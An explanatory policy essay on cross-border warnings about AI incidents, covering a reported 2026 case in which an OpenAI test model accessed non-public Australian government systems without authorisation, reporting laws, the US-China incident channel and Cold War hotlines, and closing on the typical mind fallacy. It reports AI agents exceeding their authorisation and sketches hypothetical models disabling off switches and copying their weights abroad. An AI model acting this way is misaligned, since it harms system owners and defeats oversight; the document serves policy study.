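If copies of an AI system attacked computer networks in several countries, the incident would probably begin like Chernobyl. The developer would know first and have strong reasons to keep quiet. Its government would also have strong reasons to keep quiet if rivals might exploit the news. Other countries could still discover the attack from the damage to their own networks, much as Sweden identified a reactor accident from radioactive dust in its own air. To be prepared, they would need people ready to compare records from many victims within hours. They would have more trouble than Sweden did in identifying the source, because an AI system can disguise where an attack comes from. They might also find no trace of copies that were hiding and doing no damage.

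A threshold like the asteroid network's 1% would be hard to apply to AI, because three centres working independently could not expect to agree on the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. Governments could instead use events that investigators can confirm as triggers, such as a model's weights leaving the developer's control or an agent disabling its own off switch. These are closer to the smallpox rule, under which a single case is enough. There is also no AI counterpart yet to the asteroid warning network, with a mandate to issue a formal notice to every government.

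Whether one actor could stop an AI system depends on where its copies are running. If they are all on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to stop them within minutes, faster than any central bank could lend. Once they are on other people's machines, the incident becomes more like COVID-19, with each government trying to protect itself and the system able to continue wherever the response is weakest. A COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days after scientists had the genome, while an AI system could copy itself many times in a day.

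Governments could borrow the idea of a standing line from the central banks. A and D could settle the terms of emergency computing for D's hospitals before any incident, so that A wouldn't have to improvise an offer during one. The line would have to run on machines that the suspect system could not reach. It would also need to be open to countries that A doesn't particularly like, since a copy of the system left running there would be just as dangerous.

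## The 2026 Medicare incident and the duty to warn other countries

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website. As with Chernobyl, the people responsible knew before the affected country did. The harm was small, but the Prime Minister's office didn't learn of the incident until 92 days after it happened. No rule on AI incidents clearly required anyone to tell it sooner.

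### What the model did

OpenAI trains its models to answer detailed questions by searching public information. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of the company's account. OpenAI was testing an internal model that it never meant to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and began doing things nobody had authorised.

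It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about spending under Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The times come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges these messages into a timeline.

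Once inside, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote some files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

OpenAI also found activity by its models at three other Australian bodies. The models obtained settings and logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and aggregate survey results that Victoria's health department may not have meant to expose. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get around access controls and failed. What they did download there appears to have been public already.

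Some outside experts doubted that the Medicare incident was a hack. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense, according to *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026). The article also raised the possibility that the government had set up the site badly. OpenAI published its fuller account three days later. The company accepts that its model did things it should not have done, so Australia needed a warning even if the site was poorly protected.

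### Where the warning slowed down

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the statistics service | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff first look at the email | 84 |
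| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

About 90% of the delay in reaching the Prime Minister's office came before OpenAI sent its email. For the first 54 days, the company seems not to have known what its model had done. It found out because other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which led the company to search billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Without that more conspicuous incident, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

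OpenAI then waited another 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company has said that it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Despite the wait, its September email was confident but wrong on an important point. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas the company's statement later that month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A short message in August, marked as provisional, would have been more useful.

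The company also chose a poor way to deliver the message, sending five paragraphs to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Earlier in September, Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while standing in for Albanese. Marles says Altman did not mention the incident, though it is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

Australian agencies also failed to notice the intrusion in the 83 days before OpenAI reported it, and Albanese asked an inquiry to find out why. Sweden had traced the Chernobyl fallout within hours of its first alarm, but radioactive dust is easier to detect in clean air than an intruder is among the ordinary visitors to a statistics website.

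Services Australia checked its inbox once a day, so somebody should probably have seen OpenAI's email on the Thursday it arrived. Staff opened it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it was sent, and began testing the claim on Monday. Analysts then moved quickly, working overnight and confirming the weakness on Tuesday, by which time they were already strengthening the system's defences.

The news travelled much more slowly between offices. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, the coordinator's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office all waited nine days for it. The institute was the body most likely to understand why a model breaking into a website on its own initiative was more serious than an ordinary software flaw. The first message to the agency's technology executives described only "a potential vulnerability".

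The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the Prime Minister's department led, traces this to how the government classifies incidents. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious hacking, but these were not designed for an AI system that nobody had told to attack. Because officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, they did not consider its wider implications early on. An official could therefore follow the usual rules correctly and still not tell the people who needed to know.

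Officials were not confident they knew what the model had done until the briefing on 22 September, twelve days after OpenAI had offered one. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked the company for details that same day. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese disclosed the breach after telephoning Altman. Both men were in New York, where it was still 23 September, the day Altman asked the UN Security Council for faster incident reporting.

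The incident tested containment very little, because the model had finished its task in June, before Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The 92 days also do not show how long Australia would take to learn of a destructive attack. Hospitals would notice within minutes if their computers stopped working, and staff who knew that patients were in danger would probably not wait until Monday. The delays are better evidence about incidents that are hard to notice, including the early stages of a dangerous one, when a system might be collecting passwords or looking for places to run copies of itself.

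### Australia's response

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote "We are sorry" in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. It said it had tightened network restrictions, expanded monitoring and added controls on live internet access. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

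Kwon also promised immediate incident reporting. In Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, the consultant Des Viranna welcomes such commitments but objects that they came only after the event, when a parliament asked for them. OpenAI had already announced a framework for disclosing unauthorised actions by its models the week before Albanese went public, but only after sending the email to Services Australia.

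As its first practical step, the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. One is to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time, including cases where a model misbehaves without causing a cyber incident. Another concerns options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

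None of this yet requires an AI company to report anything. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no starting date. Legislation is due in 2027. Services Australia and the Signals Directorate helped run the review, so they were partly judging their own work, although the findings about the government are unflattering.

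Australia could discourage companies from reporting honestly if it sets the wrong penalties. It knows about the June intrusion only because OpenAI told it, and Albanese's inquiry was to consider whether the company could face criminal charges. South Africa's experience with omicron suggests how a government or company might react to being punished for a warning. The obvious compromise is to punish concealment and late reporting much more severely than an accident that a company reports promptly. That approach is compatible with the review's call for both collaboration and accountability.

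The review also recommends that Australia encourage leading AI companies to set up research and safety work there, partly to gain leverage over them. That makes sense for a country with no leading developer of its own, because it can more easily enforce its laws against a company with staff and property in the country. But hosting them may also make the government more reluctant to offend a large employer.

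### Who had to warn whom?

OpenAI directly warned the organisation its model had entered. In a more dangerous incident, a government might also want an official warning from the United States, where the company is based. The nuclear accident convention requires states to warn each other if radiation may cross a border, but no equivalent convention covers AI.

General international law might help a little. In the *Corfu Channel* case, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned them because it must have known about the mines. By analogy, a government that knows a system on its territory is attacking another country probably has to warn that country. But this duty depends on what the government knows, and nothing in the tabled timeline suggests that OpenAI told the US government about the Medicare incident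 before it told Australia. Laws that make developers report to their own governments therefore matter to other countries too.

Three sets of rules impose deadlines on the largest developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), compares these rules with China's.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
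| California's SB 53 | State emergency office, or another appropriate authority if the danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms | Voluntary, but developers may use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |

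None of the three requires a developer to notify the government of a country outside the jurisdiction that made the rule. The EU Code comes closest to an international warning system, because an American company that follows it must report to Brussels, and the news may then reach several governments, though not Australia's. California's SB 53 requires a 24-hour report to an appropriate authority, which could conceivably be foreign but need not be. It also allows state officials to share reports with the federal government, which could then tell an ally, but neither step is required.

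The Medicare incident might not have triggered any of these deadlines. Nobody was hurt, and most of SB 53's triggers require physical harm or a catastrophe. The EU's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches looks like the best fit, but it is doubtful whether it covers an unreleased model that enters a website in Australia.

If a 72-hour rule had required a report to the affected country, and the clock had started on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Such a deadline can't shorten the time a company takes to notice what its model has done, which was the longest delay in this case. It also gives a company a reason to put off deciding that an incident has occurred, just as a government can delay its report to the WHO by assessing an outbreak slowly. The EU Code reduces that incentive by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

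A warning to one country can also help others. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed US Census and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack the Education Department's website (DiMolfetta 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). The Australian review also mentions comparable incidents abroad involving Anthropic. A government that had heard about the Medicare incident in August could have searched its own records for similar visitors, but the warning would have had to come from OpenAI because Australia didn't yet know about the incident.

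### The gap in companies' safety policies

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that say which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. The policies contain clear internal triggers for strengthening safeguards or withholding a model, but they lack explicit triggers for messier situations, such as when a model has escaped but cannot improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

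Mengesha attributes this neglect partly to free riding. Companies also gain from keeping their intentions vague, because a published commitment leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. The argument fits the Medicare incident reasonably well. OpenAI could have set up a direct line to Australia's cyber agencies at very little expense, but it had no obvious commercial reason to do so until June.

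The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry would then compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

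A registry of response plans might have exposed the problems in Canberra beforehand, without anyone having to predict this particular incident. If OpenAI had filed a plan to finish its investigation before emailing the affected organisation, Australian officials could have asked it to call the Signals Directorate earlier. Services Australia's plan might have shown that the agency had no instructions for a breach by an AI system acting without orders.

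Mengesha suggests that transparency may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. That is plausible where the parties only need reassurance about each other, as in a stag hunt. But in the climate experiments Mengesha cites, most players broke their pledges when they did not know where the danger began. Filed plans for a vaguely defined AI emergency could be just as unreliable, so the bonds may matter more than the disclosure. A national registry would also do little for other countries unless they could read the relevant plans, and rival powers would be reluctant to reveal theirs.

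### National emergency plans

China has integrated AI into its ordinary emergency planning more than many countries have. Its National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services that define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

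The guidelines divide the work into four phases. Providers prepare for incidents and try to prevent them, watch for early signs, deal with any incident that occurs, and then repair the damage. China's general emergency law uses the same phases, and officials have followed them in natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies. That could save time in a crisis, because officials would know the procedure even if the danger was unfamiliar. Australia struggled partly because the June incident did not fit any procedure its officials knew.

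China has a category for AI incidents, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that its existing AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophic risks such as loss of control remains underdeveloped. Guidelines for AI services may also not cover a model that a company is still testing internally, as OpenAI was in June.

Some Chinese developers and researchers have gone beyond the official rules. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, later proposed "yellow lines" that would trigger extra safeguards and "red lines" that could halt a model's development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves but has not published the results, so other countries can't use them to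 prepare.

Zhang and colleagues want China to require safety policies from all leading developers, with measures agreed in advance for each dangerous capability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The requirement would be a sensible addition to the first two phases, but Mengesha's objection would still apply, because a company can have a strict internal policy and not know whom to contact abroad. China's agreement with the United States on AI incidents addresses part of that problem, but only between those two countries.

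Most countries have built institutions faster than they have learned to use them together. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries found them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker at evaluating AI systems, verifying developers' claims and holding developers accountable. In incident response, it found clear gaps in reporting, cross-border cooperation and learning from past incidents. The Medicare incident shows why a list of institutions can be a misleading guide to preparedness. Australia had a cyber coordinator, an AI safety institute and an operations centre staffed around the clock, but the warning still sat in an inbox.

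The definition of an incident can leave out the cases that governments most need to learn from. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event that leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. A model that enters a government system, takes a few files and harms nobody might not qualify. The conference also recommends sharing near misses, and a reporting law would need to require reports of them. If the law covered any unauthorised entry by an AI system into somebody else's computers, a company could decide within hours whether it had to report, without first working out how much damage the system had done.

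## The US-China incident channel

No treaty obliged the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare incident. The United States and China have at least agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. They made the agreement during President Xi Jinping's state visit of 23–25 September 2026, when they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

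Before 2026, the two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, according to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when Trump visited China in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held a first session in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, worked on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

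### What the two governments published

Each government described the dialogue and the channel in three sentences, the US in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both descriptions together.

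| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text probably covers the same technology. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. An official who wanted to keep quiet about an incident could still use this difference to argue that the system involved was ordinary AI. An October meeting would have satisfied the American wording on dates but not the Chinese. In both texts, the channel is still to be built.

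It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the channel.

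BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, but nothing in Xinhua's account supports this. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or any result from one. The governments could perhaps count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, but engineers and duty officers would still have no contact to call.

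### What remains undecided

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel at a dinner in New York on 10 November, which EconoTimes covered in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said either government could use it to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary lists neither topic.

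Neither government has said who will staff the channel. The US Treasury and China's commerce ministry have been prominent in the talks, but neither normally investigates cyberattacks. The two militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so if a stray AI agent entered a military network, officials might not know which channel to use.

There is also no public definition of a reportable incident. It is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A narrow rule might cover only AI systems that interfere with nuclear forces or power grids. A broad one might cover any model that enters a foreign computer without permission, which would have included the Medicare incident if the website had been Chinese. The narrow rule would spare both governments embarrassment but exclude the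 early, quiet stage of an incident, when a warning would be most useful.

The two governments also have not said what the receiver of a warning should do next. It might have to reply within an hour, keep the warning secret, or search its own networks. Bessent's description covers only warnings about the sender's own models. A government whose networks were under attack by unknown agents would want to ask, "Is this yours?", as Sweden asked Moscow during the Chernobyl accident. An agreement requiring each side to answer such questions would help even when the side whose models were involved had not noticed the problem.

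### Why a warning is hard to send and to believe

To give a useful warning, the sender has to reveal something about what its model can do. If American officials report that a model broke out of a secure test environment and found a new flaw in a common operating system, they also tell China how good the model is at hacking. They might therefore send a vague message, which would be less useful and look less honest.

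The receiver may also suspect a trick. An attacker could describe a deliberate operation as an accident to avoid retaliation, or send a warning that persuades the other side to shut down networks it needs. Even a file sent to help identify the stray model could contain spyware.

Suppose Chinese officials find an American company's AI agents in their networks and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington then sends a message calling it an accident. If the officials believe Washington would send this message 60% of the time after a real accident and 30% of the time to cover an attack, their confidence that it was an accident should rise from 50% to only 67%. Now suppose the message also explains how to find and disable every known copy of the agents. If they believe Washington would send this fuller message 60% of the time after an accident but only 3% of the time after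 an attack, their confidence should rise to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a warning has to contain information that a dishonest sender would be reluctant to reveal.

An accident can also look like an attack. Investigators might trace the agents to an American company's software on American machines without knowing whether anyone had ordered them to attack. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaders have minutes to judge whether the other government is responsible.

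Precautions can then make matters worse. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The other state responds, and both may end up worse off. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is most severe when attackers have the advantage over defenders and states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions often hold for hacking. If American teams scanned Chinese machines for missing copies of a model, China could reasonably see the scans as preparation for an attack. If China then put its own hackers on alert, the United States would have reason to worry too.

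Washington and Beijing also have very little trust in each other. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Before the summit, some Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks only because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). The two governments were also still arguing over US limits on AI chip exports when their leaders met in Shenzhen (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

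### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline known as the "red telephone," which was never a telephone. The hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to send, decode and translate. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, relied on a Western Union messenger who collected his coded telegrams by bicycle. Khrushchev finally had his offer to remove the missiles read out on Moscow radio because that was faster.

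The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on the hotline in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. It consisted of teleprinters connected by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language. The designers preferred writing to speech because it gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. Operators tested the line every hour, and the Americans often sent passages from literature.

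The Washington-Moscow hotline's first important use was during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two sides exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. The United States sent aircraft from its carriers to help, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. The planes could have looked like the start of an American attack, and an AI channel would have to prevent similar misunderstandings. Soviet ships following the American fleet could check Johnson's message by watching where the planes went, but Chinese officials could not so easily check an American message about a stray AI model.

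The hotline did not ensure that governments told the truth or shared information. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan leader. In 1986, Moscow did not use the hotline to report the explosion at Chernobyl.

The AI channel still lacks rules on when one government must warn the other and what the sender must do. The United States and the Soviet Union set such rules for nuclear incidents in a second agreement in 1971, eight years after opening their hotline. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. AI development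 is unlikely to leave governments eight years to agree on similar rules.

The United States and Russia later agreed on a line for computer incidents too, and from 2013 they could report them through the centres that already exchanged notices about missiles. The Obama administration used this line in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election. The warning was delivered, but it did not settle the dispute over Russia's involvement, which Moscow continued to deny.

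China's record with hotlines is discouraging. It has had a leaders' hotline with the United States since 1998 and a defence line since 2008. Yet when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Chinese officials have tended to withhold military contact when relations are bad and it matters most.

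### A laboratory loses track of a model

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday in January, engineers at a laboratory in San Francisco discover that an unreleased model has copied its own weights to rented machines abroad. The model is very good at hacking. The engineers trace some copies to a cloud provider in Shanghai but cannot find the rest. It is 9 p.m. in Washington and 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

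The company first has to tell the US government. If nobody has been hurt, it may have no legal duty to report immediately. It also may not know which agency handles the channel. In this example, a company executive has the right phone number, and a senior official hears about the incident within an hour.

The official must then get permission to warn China. Intelligence agencies may object strongly, because the Shanghai copies include the full weights, which would give a rival the model itself rather than the partial imitation it could get by training on the model's outputs. Warning Beijing would tell it where to find one of America's most valuable commercial secrets. Some officials might prefer to hack into the provider and secretly delete the copies. But if Chinese investigators noticed, they would see a genuine American attack, and a later claim that the incident had begun by accident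 would be hard to believe.

At 2 a.m., Washington decides to send a message. A good one would contain:

- what happened, when, and that nobody ordered it;
- file names and traffic patterns that identify the copies;
- a plain warning that the model may break into other networks;
- what the United States is doing about the copies on its own side;
- a request to disconnect the machines, with a named engineer to call and a time for the next update.

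It can leave out how the company trained the model and how it scored on tests.

The message reaches Beijing within seconds, at 3 p.m. local time on Saturday. A duty officer has to recognise its importance and pass it to the internet regulator, the security services and the cloud provider. In the Medicare incident, this kind of internal forwarding took nine days.

The provider's engineers find the copies by 5 p.m. and discover that one has entered a ministry's network. Because Washington had warned that this might happen, the discovery supports its account. If Washington had hidden the model's hacking skills to protect a secret, the discovery would have looked like evidence of espionage.

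By 6 p.m. the provider has disconnected the machines, eight hours after the engineers in San Francisco noticed the problem. Beijing will want to keep the disks as evidence, while Washington will want the weights deleted. They could agree in advance that the host keeps the activity logs and deletes the model, but the United States would have no sure way to check that nobody had copied it. The two governments would also have to find the missing copies. Some may be in Germany or Brazil, which are outside the US-China channel, so somebody would have to warn them separately.

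If the laboratory were in Shanghai and the stray copies in Virginia, other steps would cause the delay. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a warning about one of those models would reveal fewer secrets. But Chinese officials might wait for approval from senior leaders before admitting a failure to Washington. They would also expect the news to leak, since American agencies would have to tell private cloud companies where to look. If China thought Congress would respond with new sanctions, it would have the same reason to stay silent as countries that expected flight bans for reporting new COVID-19 variants.

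### How much the agreement is worth

Some analysts think the agreement is a useful start. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, acknowledge in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, but they want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the summit, says in its headline that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stable relations less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

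Wang's point matters because Trump and Xi will eventually leave office. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing arrangement modelled on the 1998 agreement under which the two navies and air forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks are an imperfect model, since China cancelled them in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The two sides resumed them in 2024, but the talks would have been no help in an emergency in between.

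Christopher LaRoche is more doubtful. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he cites Cold War contacts as an example of crisis communication but argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes' summary, he fears that one side could misread a technical event as an attack. His seems the most important criticism of the current channel, though officials could address much of it without a treaty. Both sides could take the same list of ten hypothetical incidents, mark the ones they would report, and discuss the differences.

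Sarah Kreps of Cornell University sees competition between the two countries as a deeper problem. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she says that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". Her argument is a strong objection to a joint slowdown but a weaker one to sharing warnings, because a government can report a model that is out of control and still go on building a better one. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, though he too thinks distrust could get in the way.

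Other critics worry that the talks could go too far. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns the United States against drifting into enforceable limits on its AI companies, which other countries could use to catch up. The Trump administration took a similar position at the UN, which helps explain why a channel was possible when a treaty was not. Neither government had to give up anything to agree to the channel, so the agreement is weak evidence that either would send a warning that harmed its own interests.

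The two governments could learn whether the channel works before a disaster by testing it every day, as the operators of the 1963 hotline did every hour, and by using it to report minor incidents that cause little embarrassment. If Beijing received a dozen accurate reports about small American failures, its officials would have some reason to believe the next one.

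## The typical mind fallacy and other errors in predicting people's responses

The typical mind fallacy is the mistake of assuming that other people think, feel and respond as one does. It can arise when people predict others' responses by imagining themselves in their place, which is the quickest method and often works. An official in Beijing who receives a warning from Washington might use this method to guess what the Americans will do next, and forecasters do much the same when they predict how governments would react to a dangerous AI system.

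The term spread through *Generalizing From One Example* (2009), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. Alexander credits it to a former professor, David Berman, who illustrated it with a Victorian debate over whether people literally see pictures in their minds. Francis Galton settled the debate with detailed surveys. He found that a few people had images as vivid as sight and about 3% had none. Both groups had assumed that everyone else was like them, and those without images thought the others were speaking in metaphors.

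Alexander extended the idea from mental imagery to personality. As a schoolteacher, he tried the creative lessons he would have loved as a pupil, but they failed. The methods that worked were close to the ones he had hated. By 2012, economics blogs such as Econlib (2012) were using the term.

LessWrong's *Typical mind fallacy* also describes the opposite mistake, the "atypical mind fallacy" of believing that nobody else thinks as you do. Someone who worries about AI and assumes that hardly anyone else does would be making this mistake. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

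Psychologists and intelligence analysts have names for several related errors.

| Term | What goes wrong | Example in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Typical mind fallacy | Someone assumes that others think and feel as they do | A minister whom the evidence frightens expects it to frighten the whole cabinet |
| False consensus effect | People who make a choice think it more common than people who make the opposite choice do | Supporters of a shutdown guess that 60% of officials agree with them, while opponents guess that 35% favour one |
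| Pluralistic ignorance | Most members of a group misjudge what the group thinks | Most officials privately want a shutdown, but each believes that most others don't |
| Mirror-imaging | Analysts expect a foreign government to reason as their own would | A's analysts expect D to shut down because A would |

Mirror-imaging has caused some intelligence failures. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American analysts, although the party that had just taken power had campaigned on acquiring nuclear weapons. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure, partly blamed an assumption that everybody thought like Americans. On the Soviet side, Ken Alibek made the same mistake when he assumed that the United States was also secretly making biological weapons.

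### The sandwich-board experiment

The classic evidence on false consensus comes from Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They asked 80 Stanford students, who thought they were in a study of communication, to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The sign read "Eat at Joe's" for half the students and "Repent" for the others. Students could refuse and still get course credit. After choosing privately, they estimated how many others would agree to wear the sign.

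| Sign | Students who agreed | Average guess by those who agreed | Average guess by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 28 of 40 (70%) | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Repent | 20 of 40 (50%) | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Both | 48 of 80 (60%) | 62.2% | 33.0% |

Both the students who agreed and those who refused thought that most people would choose as they had. Those who agreed came very close to the actual overall figure, but this was partly luck, because they guessed too low for one sign and too high for the other.

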